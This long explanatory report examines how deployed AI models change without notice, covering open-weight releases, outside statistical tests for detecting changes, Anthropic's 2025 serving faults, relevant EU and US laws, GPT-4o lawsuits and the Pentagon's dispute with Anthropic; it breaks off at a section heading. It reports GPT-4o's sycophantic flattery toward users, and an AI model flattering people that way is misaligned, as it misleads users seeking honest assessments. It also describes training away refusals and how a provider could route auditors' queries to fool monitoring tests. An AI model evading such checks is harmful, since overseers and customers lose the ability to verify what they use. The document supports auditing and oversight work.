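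Small organizations can spend less by running a smaller model or by paying an independent company to host an open one, though they must then trust that company to run the version it advertises. The largest Gemma 4 model that Google listed in April 2026 has 31 billion parameters and, at half a byte per parameter, would fit on a single high-end graphics card. It is much weaker than Kimi but may be good enough for routine summaries, which the clinic could check by testing it on its 300 notes.

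### Releases that nobody can undo

Published weights can't be recalled, which protects users from unwanted changes but also makes mistakes permanent. OpenAI needed about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o. If it had published those weights, people could have kept using them indefinitely. The maker of an open model can release a better version, but it can't make anyone switch or cut off a criminal's access to the old one. People with modest skills can also train away a model's refusals.

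Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish these fixes before the update reaches users. If a company found that its hosted model was helping people build such attacks, it could tighten the filters the same day.

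Supporters of open release can reply that the delay gives defenders time. If open models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a free tool of similar strength. This is a good argument about old weaknesses, but in the Firefox test the fix itself revealed the weakness, so the extra time helps only if users receive the fix quickly.

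When the fault is one of behavior, such as flattery or political bias, a bad open release reaches only people who choose to download it or whose host adopts it, and copies already in use stay as they were. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, by contrast, reached most ChatGPT users within days without their choosing it. A maker can also offer the model as a hosted service first and find some faults before the release becomes permanent. Moonshot, for example, opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend, so a 12-day trial would probably have revealed it, though a subtler fault could easily have gone unnoticed.

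The case for publishing a model's weights is therefore strongest when its abilities are no longer dangerous by current standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far stronger open models are available, so publishing its weights would give attackers little new. It would also give the people who miss GPT-4o a copy that OpenAI could never retire. But some of them had become emotionally dependent on it, and OpenAI could not send their messages to a safer model if they ran GPT-4o at home.

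## Testing from outside for unannounced changes

People who can't run a model themselves can check whether a company has changed it by asking it the same questions at two different times and comparing the answers. This is hard because a model often gives different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed it. Researchers have worked on the problem since 2023, and the cheapest test now costs about 14 cents a year per model.

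### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same eight sets of tasks. GPT-3.5 improved on several, but GPT-4 seemed to have become much worse at some. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent. The result that drew the most attention came from an early version of the study, in which the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts.

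The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100 percent by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no", without doing any arithmetic. They tried the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers with no prime factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. They concluded that the model's behavior had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost any ability. Companies seldom repeat the general training that gives a model most of its abilities, but they often repeat post-training, which can change which abilities the model uses for a given prompt.

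Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to a later version of their study, and the new results largely support the criticism.

| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes it got right | Composites it got right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 488 of 500 | 352 of 500 | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 12 of 500 | 499 of 500 | 51.1% |

The June score is about what random guessing would get, but GPT-4 may not have had much ability to lose. The researchers drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all the rest prime would match the March score of about 84 percent.

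The change in habits still mattered to users. The researchers had told the models to think step by step. GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average in March, but in June it did not follow the instruction and wrote about four. Programs failed because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When the researchers removed the marks, they found that the share of working programs had risen from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June. But a business whose software fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have found it broken.

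OpenAI had labeled the two snapshots as different versions, so the study measured how much an update can change a model but did not uncover an unannounced update. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

### Telling a change from chance

Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey twice to each of two GPT-3.5 snapshots, one from March and one from June. The March snapshot changed 2.8 percent of its answers from one run to the next, and the June snapshot changed 7 percent. The two snapshots differed from each other on 27 percent of answers, far more than chance would explain. A smaller difference would have been hard to distinguish from the variation between runs.

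A model's answers can vary even when the randomness in its choice of words is turned off, because the company's machines process many users' requests together and the mix can slightly alter the arithmetic. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran two open models on their own machines and compared the answers with those from commercial hosts. The models were set to always choose the most likely word, but across 100 questions the answers never matched exactly.

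Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole sets of answers, using what statisticians call a two-sample test. They measure the similarity of two answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate

D = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

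If both sets come from the same model, D is zero on average. If the model has changed, answers tend to be more similar within each set than between the sets, and D is positive.

Suppose a user asks a model four times in May to judge a business plan in three words. It answers "needs more work" three times and "needs much work" once. In June, it answers "what great work" three times and "what nice work" once. Within each month, pairs of answers share 2.5 words on average. A May answer and a June answer share only one word, "work". D is therefore 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 1 = 3.

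To check whether a D of 3 is high, the user pools the eight answers and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. Only two of the 70 splits give a D of 3 or more, the real one and the same one with the groups swapped. If nothing had changed, a result this extreme would come up about 3 percent of the time, which is below the usual 5 percent limit. But if the fourth June answer had been "needs more work", D would fall to about 1.6, and 10 of the 70 splits, or 14 percent, would give a D at least that high. The user could then no longer rule out chance, even though three of the four June answers would still be flattering.

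A real test needs more answers than this. Gao and colleagues used 20 to 25 prompts, with about 10 answers to each. They tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantizing them. In the median case, it detected the alteration 77.4 percent of the time, a rate statisticians call the test's power.

They then used the test on nine companies that hosted Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The researchers limited the false alarm rate to 1 percent, so chance alone should have flagged fewer than one endpoint. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one gave answers about as far from the real Llama's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, a host whose endpoints all passed. Anyone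 can rerun the test with the published software, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

A failed test doesn't prove that a host is cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts choose their own randomness settings, hidden prompts and software, usually without documenting them, and that auditors can mistake these choices for a different model.

Closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 have no published weights, so outsiders can only compare a model's current answers with its earlier ones. Someone must have collected those earlier answers before the change.

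### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely options for each token, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. If the probability of a certain word rose from 40 to 40.6 percent, a tester who saw only the words would need about 100,000 answers from before the change and as many from after to detect it reliably. A tester who could see the probabilities would need only enough readings to average out their small fluctuations.

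*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and compares the average probabilities from two periods. In experiments with small open models, the test could detect a single step of extra training on one conversation. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

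They also watched 189 endpoints from 10 companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open models, whose users might have expected more stability because the weights are public. The researchers found one change at xAI, to Grok 4, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Those endpoints included a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, so OpenAI seems to have kept its promise about that snapshot. But the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details.

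Only 23 percent of the endpoints that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many AI companies, returned probabilities. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the companies that did not return them. A company can also make such tests harder without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

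*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for probabilities by finding prompts for which a model gives two possible first words almost equal scores. The method works best at a very low temperature. If the two words have scores *a* and *b*, the odds of the first over the second are e^((a − b)/T), where T is the temperature. When the scores are equal, each word comes up half the time. If a tiny change to the model then raises *a* by 0.05, the first word's share rises from 50 to only 51 percent at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99 percent at a temperature of 0.01. The second word almost disappears, so a handful of answers is enough to show the change.

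The researchers find such prompts by sending many very short ones, three times each, and keeping those that produce different answers. They found at least one at 78 percent of 131 endpoints. They then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, sending five prompts three times each, and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

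| Method | What the API must provide | Cost of hourly checks for a year | A small change it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (2024) | Text | $146 | Further training on 1,000 examples, more than half the time |
| Token probabilities (2025) | Probabilities for the first token | $0.14 | One training step |
| Undecided prompts (2026) | Text, at a temperature near zero | About $2.20 | One training step, somewhat less reliably |

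The last method loses most of its sensitivity with models that accept only the default temperature, as Anthropic's newest do.

Other researchers look for a cruder change, in which a company or reseller charges for one model and supplies another. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that uses 80 answers per check. The test flagged 78 percent of swapped models and only 8 percent of cases in which the same model had a slightly different temperature, but it also flagged 61 percent of cases in which the same model did more or less reasoning. It could therefore flag a cut in thinking time, like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.2 in January 2026, as a swapped model.

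A swap is much harder to detect if it affects only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model into those of the original. When 20 percent of the answers came from the quantized model, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on resellers that claim to offer official models, warns against treating a pass as proof that a seller is honest.

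### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse and less consistent. Some got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English text, or code with obvious errors. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

- From August 5, software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its machines made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent.
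- On August 25 a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. This produced the foreign characters.
- On August 25 or 26 new code for choosing words exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most likely word sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether. Anthropic had unknowingly been hiding this fault since December 2024 with a fix for another problem, which it then removed because it thought the cause was gone.

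About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a person's next messages tended to go to the same servers. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the first fault began, and finished applying the fix everywhere on September 18. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it find the faults. The Decoder reported that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

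The company's own tests missed the faults for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores hardly moved. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users had submitted them as feedback. The three faults had different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. A software engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) thought this plan relied too much on testing the whole model, and was surprised that Anthropic seemed to have no automatic tests of individual pieces of code.

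An outside monitor might not have done much better. If it had sent 15 requests per check, and each request was equally likely to be misrouted, it would have had an 11 percent chance of reaching a wrong server in early August and a 93 percent chance in the worst hour. But the routing was sticky, so its requests might all have gone to healthy servers. Even if one had reached a wrong server, a single odd answer in 15 would have looked like ordinary variation.

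Engineers triggered these faults with changes meant to improve speed and capacity. Nobody had decided that Claude should answer differently, but users could not tell that from the answers. Anthropic felt it had to state that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and outsiders had no way to check this.

### What an outside test cannot show

A test can show that a model's answers changed and roughly when, but not who changed them or why, because a rogue employee's edit, a more compact way of storing the weights and a compiler fault can all shift the same probabilities. Finding the person responsible requires the company's own records, and the replies from Lambda and Nebius suggest how willing companies are to share them.

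Tests are also poor at detecting changes aimed at particular topics. The one-letter test might register a line added to a system prompt, but the result would not show what the line was about. If a company inserts text only when a conversation touches on a certain subject, the test's result would not change. To find that text, a tester has to guess the subject, as the New York Times did when it asked Grok political questions under xAI's successive prompts.

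A change aimed at a few users is even harder to detect. If a company altered the model for 1 percent of accounts, a tester with 20 accounts would have only an 18 percent chance of having at least one affected account.

Most people use chat apps, which are much harder to test than an API. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see only what an ordinary user sees, and cannot control the full prompt or the randomness of the output. Saved memories, web searches and routers also make the output vary. Both papers by Chauvin and colleagues cite the Grok edits of 2025 as a reason to monitor APIs. But xAI said the May edit changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, so a monitor connected to the API would probably have detected nothing.

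The same gap appeared at Anthropic in spring 2026, when users again complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problems to three changes made between March 4 and April 16. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it announced in the app. It had also introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning, and had added a line to the system prompt limiting most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that line. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in one measure, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. None of the changes affected the API, so even a perfect API monitor would have missed them. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and says it has built tools that make such changes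 easier to review.

Finally, a company that wanted to deceive testers could learn to recognize their questions and send only those to the original model. Cai and colleagues think the best defense is chips that can produce a signed statement of which weights and software they are running. In their trial with a small Llama model, this reduced a busy server's maximum token output by less than 3 percent. If the company agreed to provide such statements, an outsider could confirm that a closed model's weights had the same hash as last week without seeing the weights.

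## Laws that bear on unannounced changes

Regulators and courts can demand the internal records that outside testers lack. However, legislators wrote most of the relevant laws to address other problems, such as weapons, cyberattacks and faulty software subscriptions.

The table shows how these laws would apply to two cases, the unapproved edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 and the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI approved in April 2025. Several of the rules are newer than both cases, so the table treats the events as if they happened under the rules as written now, including a New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

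| Rule | Grok edit | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The regulator's copy of the prompt would be wrong, with no clear deadline for correcting it | Possibly a new risk assessment before launch |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Not a reportable incident | Not a reportable incident |
| EU Directive 2019/770 | Probably a faulty service | Users must be told; a right to leave is arguable |
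| US federal purchasing rules | Probably a breach, if an agency had bought the product | Arguably a breach, if an agency had bought the product |
| Injury lawsuits | No known injury | Possible if a user came to harm |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which they can meet by signing a voluntary code. Under Measure 7.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. The report includes a model specification, which must cover the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt".

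Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 7.1. Meta refused to sign. The AI Act still applies to companies that don't sign, and Chan notes that they are expected to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's.

The phrase "the system prompt" is ambiguous because a company can run one model under several prompts. Chan argues that signatories must provide the prompts for all of their own products that use the model, including the website, the mobile app and the API. One reason is that the AI Office needs the specification to judge whether a company's safeguards match the model's risks, and a safeguard may appear in one prompt but not another. The other is that signatories agree to consider the software around a model when they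 assess its risks. Prompts written by outside developers would not be covered, since a company can't foresee them.

A narrower reading has some support. The passage Chan relies on for the second reason begins by stating that the chapter concerns models and not AI systems, so a company could argue that one representative prompt per model is enough. Chan answers that even if the broader reading fails, the AI Office could probably obtain the other prompts under Measure 10.1, which lets it request a detailed description of how a model fits into the company's products.

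The regulator should also get more of a system prompt than the public does. The code defines a system prompt as the instructions, guidelines and contextual information a model receives before a user interaction begins. That definition seems to cover the tool instructions that Anthropic leaves out of the prompts it publishes voluntarily, but not reminders that a company inserts partway through a conversation.

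Users may not see any of this. The report goes to the AI Office, and signatories publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks (large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models). The summary need only cover the risk assessment and the safeguards, and they may remove commercially sensitive information.

### When a change requires a new report

A signatory must update its report when it has reason to believe a change has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The code's examples of such changes include new tools, more computing power for each answer, and further post-training that materially changes the model's tendencies. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

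Companies' reports on their most capable models are also due for an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, is about to be replaced or is no riskier than an established safe model. Once a company approves an updated report internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access.

The May edit to Grok's prompt fits this scheme badly, because stray remarks about South Africa are hard to describe as a danger specific to the most advanced models. Chan reads the code as requiring the prompts on file to match those in use, and mentions unauthorized changes as one way they could differ. But the code sets no separate deadline for correcting a prompt that doesn't affect the company's argument about risk. The off-topic replies lasted a few hours, so any correction would probably have reached the AI Office after they stopped. An employee who ignores a company's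 review process would probably not wait for a new risk assessment either.

Before such an edit happens, the AI Office could request documents that describe a company's processes for preventing unauthorized prompt changes, Chan suggests. These processes could count as safety measures, because someone who can insert a line about South Africa might also be able to delete an instruction to refuse help with weapons. If the AI Office had asked xAI for such documents early in 2025, it could have learned whether one person could change the prompt alone. Chan also proposes asking companies whether their submitted prompts are current and comparing those prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted.

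The GPT-4o update is a closer match, since OpenAI changed the model's tendencies through post-training. Signatories must consider public mental health when they look for systemic risks. But OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, and none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, so it might have concluded in good faith that its existing risk assessment still held. Even a new assessment with the same tests could easily have missed the sycophancy again.

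Signatories must also report serious incidents. Once they learn of their model's involvement, they have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report. This rule could have applied to GPT-4o if OpenAI had learned of a crisis involving a user in the EU and had reason to connect it with the model, but it would not have required a report just because the model was too agreeable.

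From August 2, 2026, the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Confidentiality rules cover what signatories submit, so the AI Office could question a company about its prompts without users finding out. How often it does so will depend partly on how many staff it has. When the code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the extra duties, but expected the Act's computing threshold to cover hundreds of models within a few years.

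### Reportable incidents in California and New York

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, modifies or takes a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
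- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

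The Grok edit is not reportable under any of these definitions. It was unauthorized, but it changed a prompt rather than the weights. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt. Grok did not deceive xAI, and as far as anyone can tell it was following its instructions.

OpenAI did change GPT-4o's weights, but with authorization. The law doesn't define loss of control, so a lawyer might argue that a company has lost control of a model that behaves in ways it didn't intend. That argument would be weak, since OpenAI replaced the model in about a day, and the loss of control must have caused death or bodily injury. It is also uncertain whether GPT-4o counts as a "frontier model", which takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train, because OpenAI has not published how many it used.

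SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Large developers decide for themselves when a modification is substantial and describe their method in a published safety framework. The report includes the release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, catastrophic risks. OpenAI could have published a complete report on the April update without mentioning that the model now flattered people.

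The rest of the law has the same focus. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes by insiders or outsiders, but they need not do the same for prompts. The law also protects employees who disclose a violation of it or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The OpenAI testers who thought the new GPT-4o felt off would have had trouble qualifying for this protection.

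New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version, introduced in the New York State Senate as *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same four definitions, so neither case would be reportable there. Developers have less time to report an incident, 72 hours from when they establish or reasonably believe it has occurred. Both states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

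An earlier version of the act came closer to covering the Grok edit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) listed among its safety incidents the critical failure of administrative controls, "including controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model". xAI said someone had circumvented its review process, which is arguably such a failure. But the incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

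xAI would have said that a prompt is not part of the model and that talk of South Africa endangered nobody. The state could have answered, much as Chan does, that a person who can make an unapproved edit can also remove a safety instruction. The outcome would have been uncertain, but the state would at least have had an argument. Under the final definitions, it has none.

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can require further reporting or publication to promote safety and transparency. The office could conceivably use this power to ask for logs of prompt changes, though a company might object that such a rule goes beyond the act's concern with catastrophic risk. Large developers that are privately held must also identify everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the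 company, but this requirement doesn't cover who can edit its prompts.

New York is preparing to enforce the act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the portal opened in November and that large developers must register by January 1. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 text. The state's attorney general announced an AI unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Users can't sue under the act. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first annual summary, with anonymized and combined data, is due in January 2028.

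### Consumer contracts in the EU

Consumer law deals with unannounced changes more directly, because it can apply without a catastrophe. Directive 2019/770 (EU, 2019) sets rules for digital services supplied to consumers. It covers paid subscriptions, and it also covers free services if the company uses the customer's personal data for more than supplying the service or complying with the law.

The EU's Digital Content Directive requires a service to match its contract and to have the quality that consumers can reasonably expect. Under Article 19, a company may change a continuing service beyond what is needed to meet that standard only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer doesn't have to pay extra, and the company informs the consumer clearly.

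If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. This right does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

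Suppose a subscriber in Germany pays for a year of a chatbot in advance. On June 1, the company emails subscribers that it will replace the model on June 10. If the new model is much worse at the subscriber's work, the subscriber can cancel until July 10, 30 days after the replacement, and recover the money paid for the remaining months. If the company never sends the email, the 30 days arguably never begin.

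The directive doesn't mention a chatbot's manner, so it is uncertain whether a change of tone can harm a consumer's use of the service. Under its introductory notes, harm should be judged objectively, based on the quality, functionality and other main features that are normal for services of the same type. A complaint that the new model is cold would probably fail this test if other people find the model usable. A complaint about flattery would be stronger, because many people use a chatbot to get an honest assessment of their work or plans, and the quality of the service falls if it calls every plan brilliant.

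OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the GPT-4o update did only minor harm, since users in its trials had preferred the new version and it began restoring the old one within days. But OpenAI also judged the new version bad enough to withdraw. However a court ruled on the harm, consumers were entitled to be told about even minor discretionary changes. OpenAI's release notes mentioned subtle changes in how the model responded, which may or may not be clear enough.

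OpenAI did not need to give the same notice before the rollback. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021) distinguishes changes that repair a service or keep it up to standard from the discretionary changes covered by Article 19. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o was arguably a repair.

Consumers may have an easier case over the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 than over the update, because OpenAI gave no advance notice of the removal. If losing the model did more than minor harm to subscribers' use of ChatGPT, OpenAI should have warned them and let them cancel. The model's return within days would have weakened their claim to a right to cancel.

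The Grok edit would probably have made the service faulty. xAI said the edit violated its own policies, so it could hardly argue that its contract allowed the change for a valid reason. Under the directive, a company's advertising also affects what consumers can expect, and Musk had promoted Grok 3 as "maximally truth-seeking". A customer with a faulty service can have it repaired within a reasonable time and may otherwise be entitled to a lower price or to cancel. xAI fixed the bot quickly, so most customers would have had little left to claim. People who only read Grok's replies under someone else's post may have had no contract covering the bot.

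For a continuing service, the company has to prove that the service was up to standard during the contract, which helps consumers who can't see inside it. The consumer still has to provide some evidence of a fault, which is hard when a change leaves answers looking normal, as the instruction hiding criticism of Musk and Trump did in February 2025.

Contracts give consumers little say over changes. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of generative AI services, found that none of the services it covered let consumers direct a change or control when it happened. Companies usually justify their right to alter a service by citing improvements or security. The study argues that such a justification should count only if the company informs consumers and the benefits are meant for them or actually reach them. Even when Article 19 applies in full, the consumer gets only a right to leave.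 That right helps someone who has paid for a year in advance, but it adds little for users of a free chatbot, who could always leave anyway.

### What US agencies can ask vendors to disclose

The US government can demand information as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. It told them to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and truthful when users want facts or analysis. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

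The order let vendors show compliance by disclosing a model's system prompt, specification or evaluations, and told the budget office to avoid requiring disclosure of weights where practicable. The budget office's guidance, issued in December 2025, required agencies to obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that needed more could ask about training, system prompts, content filters and tests for bias.

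An instruction to treat "white genocide" as real and raise it in unrelated conversations would be hard to reconcile with either principle. xAI could answer that it did not intend the instruction, since the edit was unauthorized. The exception for judgments that users can readily see gives vendors a reason to publish their prompts, but a vendor could also use it to defend a slanted prompt it had published. The flattering version of GPT-4o might have broken the truthfulness principle whenever an official asked it for an honest analysis.

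These rules cover what agencies buy, so a change made only to a public chatbot would not break them. They are also better suited to checking a product at the time of purchase than to catching an unannounced edit afterward. An agency could address this by requiring in the contract that the vendor report every later change to the prompt. Under the order, if a vendor fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time and the agency ends the contract, the agency can charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

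### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

Courts become involved after someone has been hurt. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods.

In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its written rules on self-harm. According to the complaint, the company's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss the subject. In May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with an instruction not to change the subject or end the conversation. The parents also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model only to take care in risky situations. They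 claim OpenAI did this to keep people using the product.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, saying that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that Raine had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. There is also a reasonable case for a rule against ending the conversation, because a flat refusal might leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which could show whether OpenAI adopted the rule for that reason.

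A written rule has no effect on a model by itself, so the parents would also have to prove that the new wording affected what OpenAI did to GPT-4o, and that this affected the answers their child received.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three from people who said ChatGPT had fed their delusions or caused other psychological harm. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. These claims are about the model's design over many months, not just the update that OpenAI withdrew. Raine died two weeks before that update began to roll out, so it can't have contributed to his death.

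By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable in any of these cases. The most relevant ruling came in a suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, over the suicide of a 14-year-old. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and allowed the family to argue that faults in the app's design were product defects. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury reached a verdict.

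If courts accept this approach, a company could have to pay for harm caused by an update even if no law required it to announce the change. But the injured person would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Nobody is known to have been injured by the Grok edit, so a suit would have had little basis, and xAI would not have had to say under oath who made the change.

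## The US government and Anthropic: who may alter or withdraw a deployed model

The US government buys AI models and also regulates the companies that make them. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems, partly because officials feared that Anthropic would change the model or stop it from working. Ordinary users have the same fear of a vendor's changes. A government can also change overnight what the public can use. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, and within hours the company had withdrawn both from everyone.

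### The dispute over two uses

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the mostly undisputed history. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

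In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

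On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

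Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3.

### What Anthropic could and couldn't change

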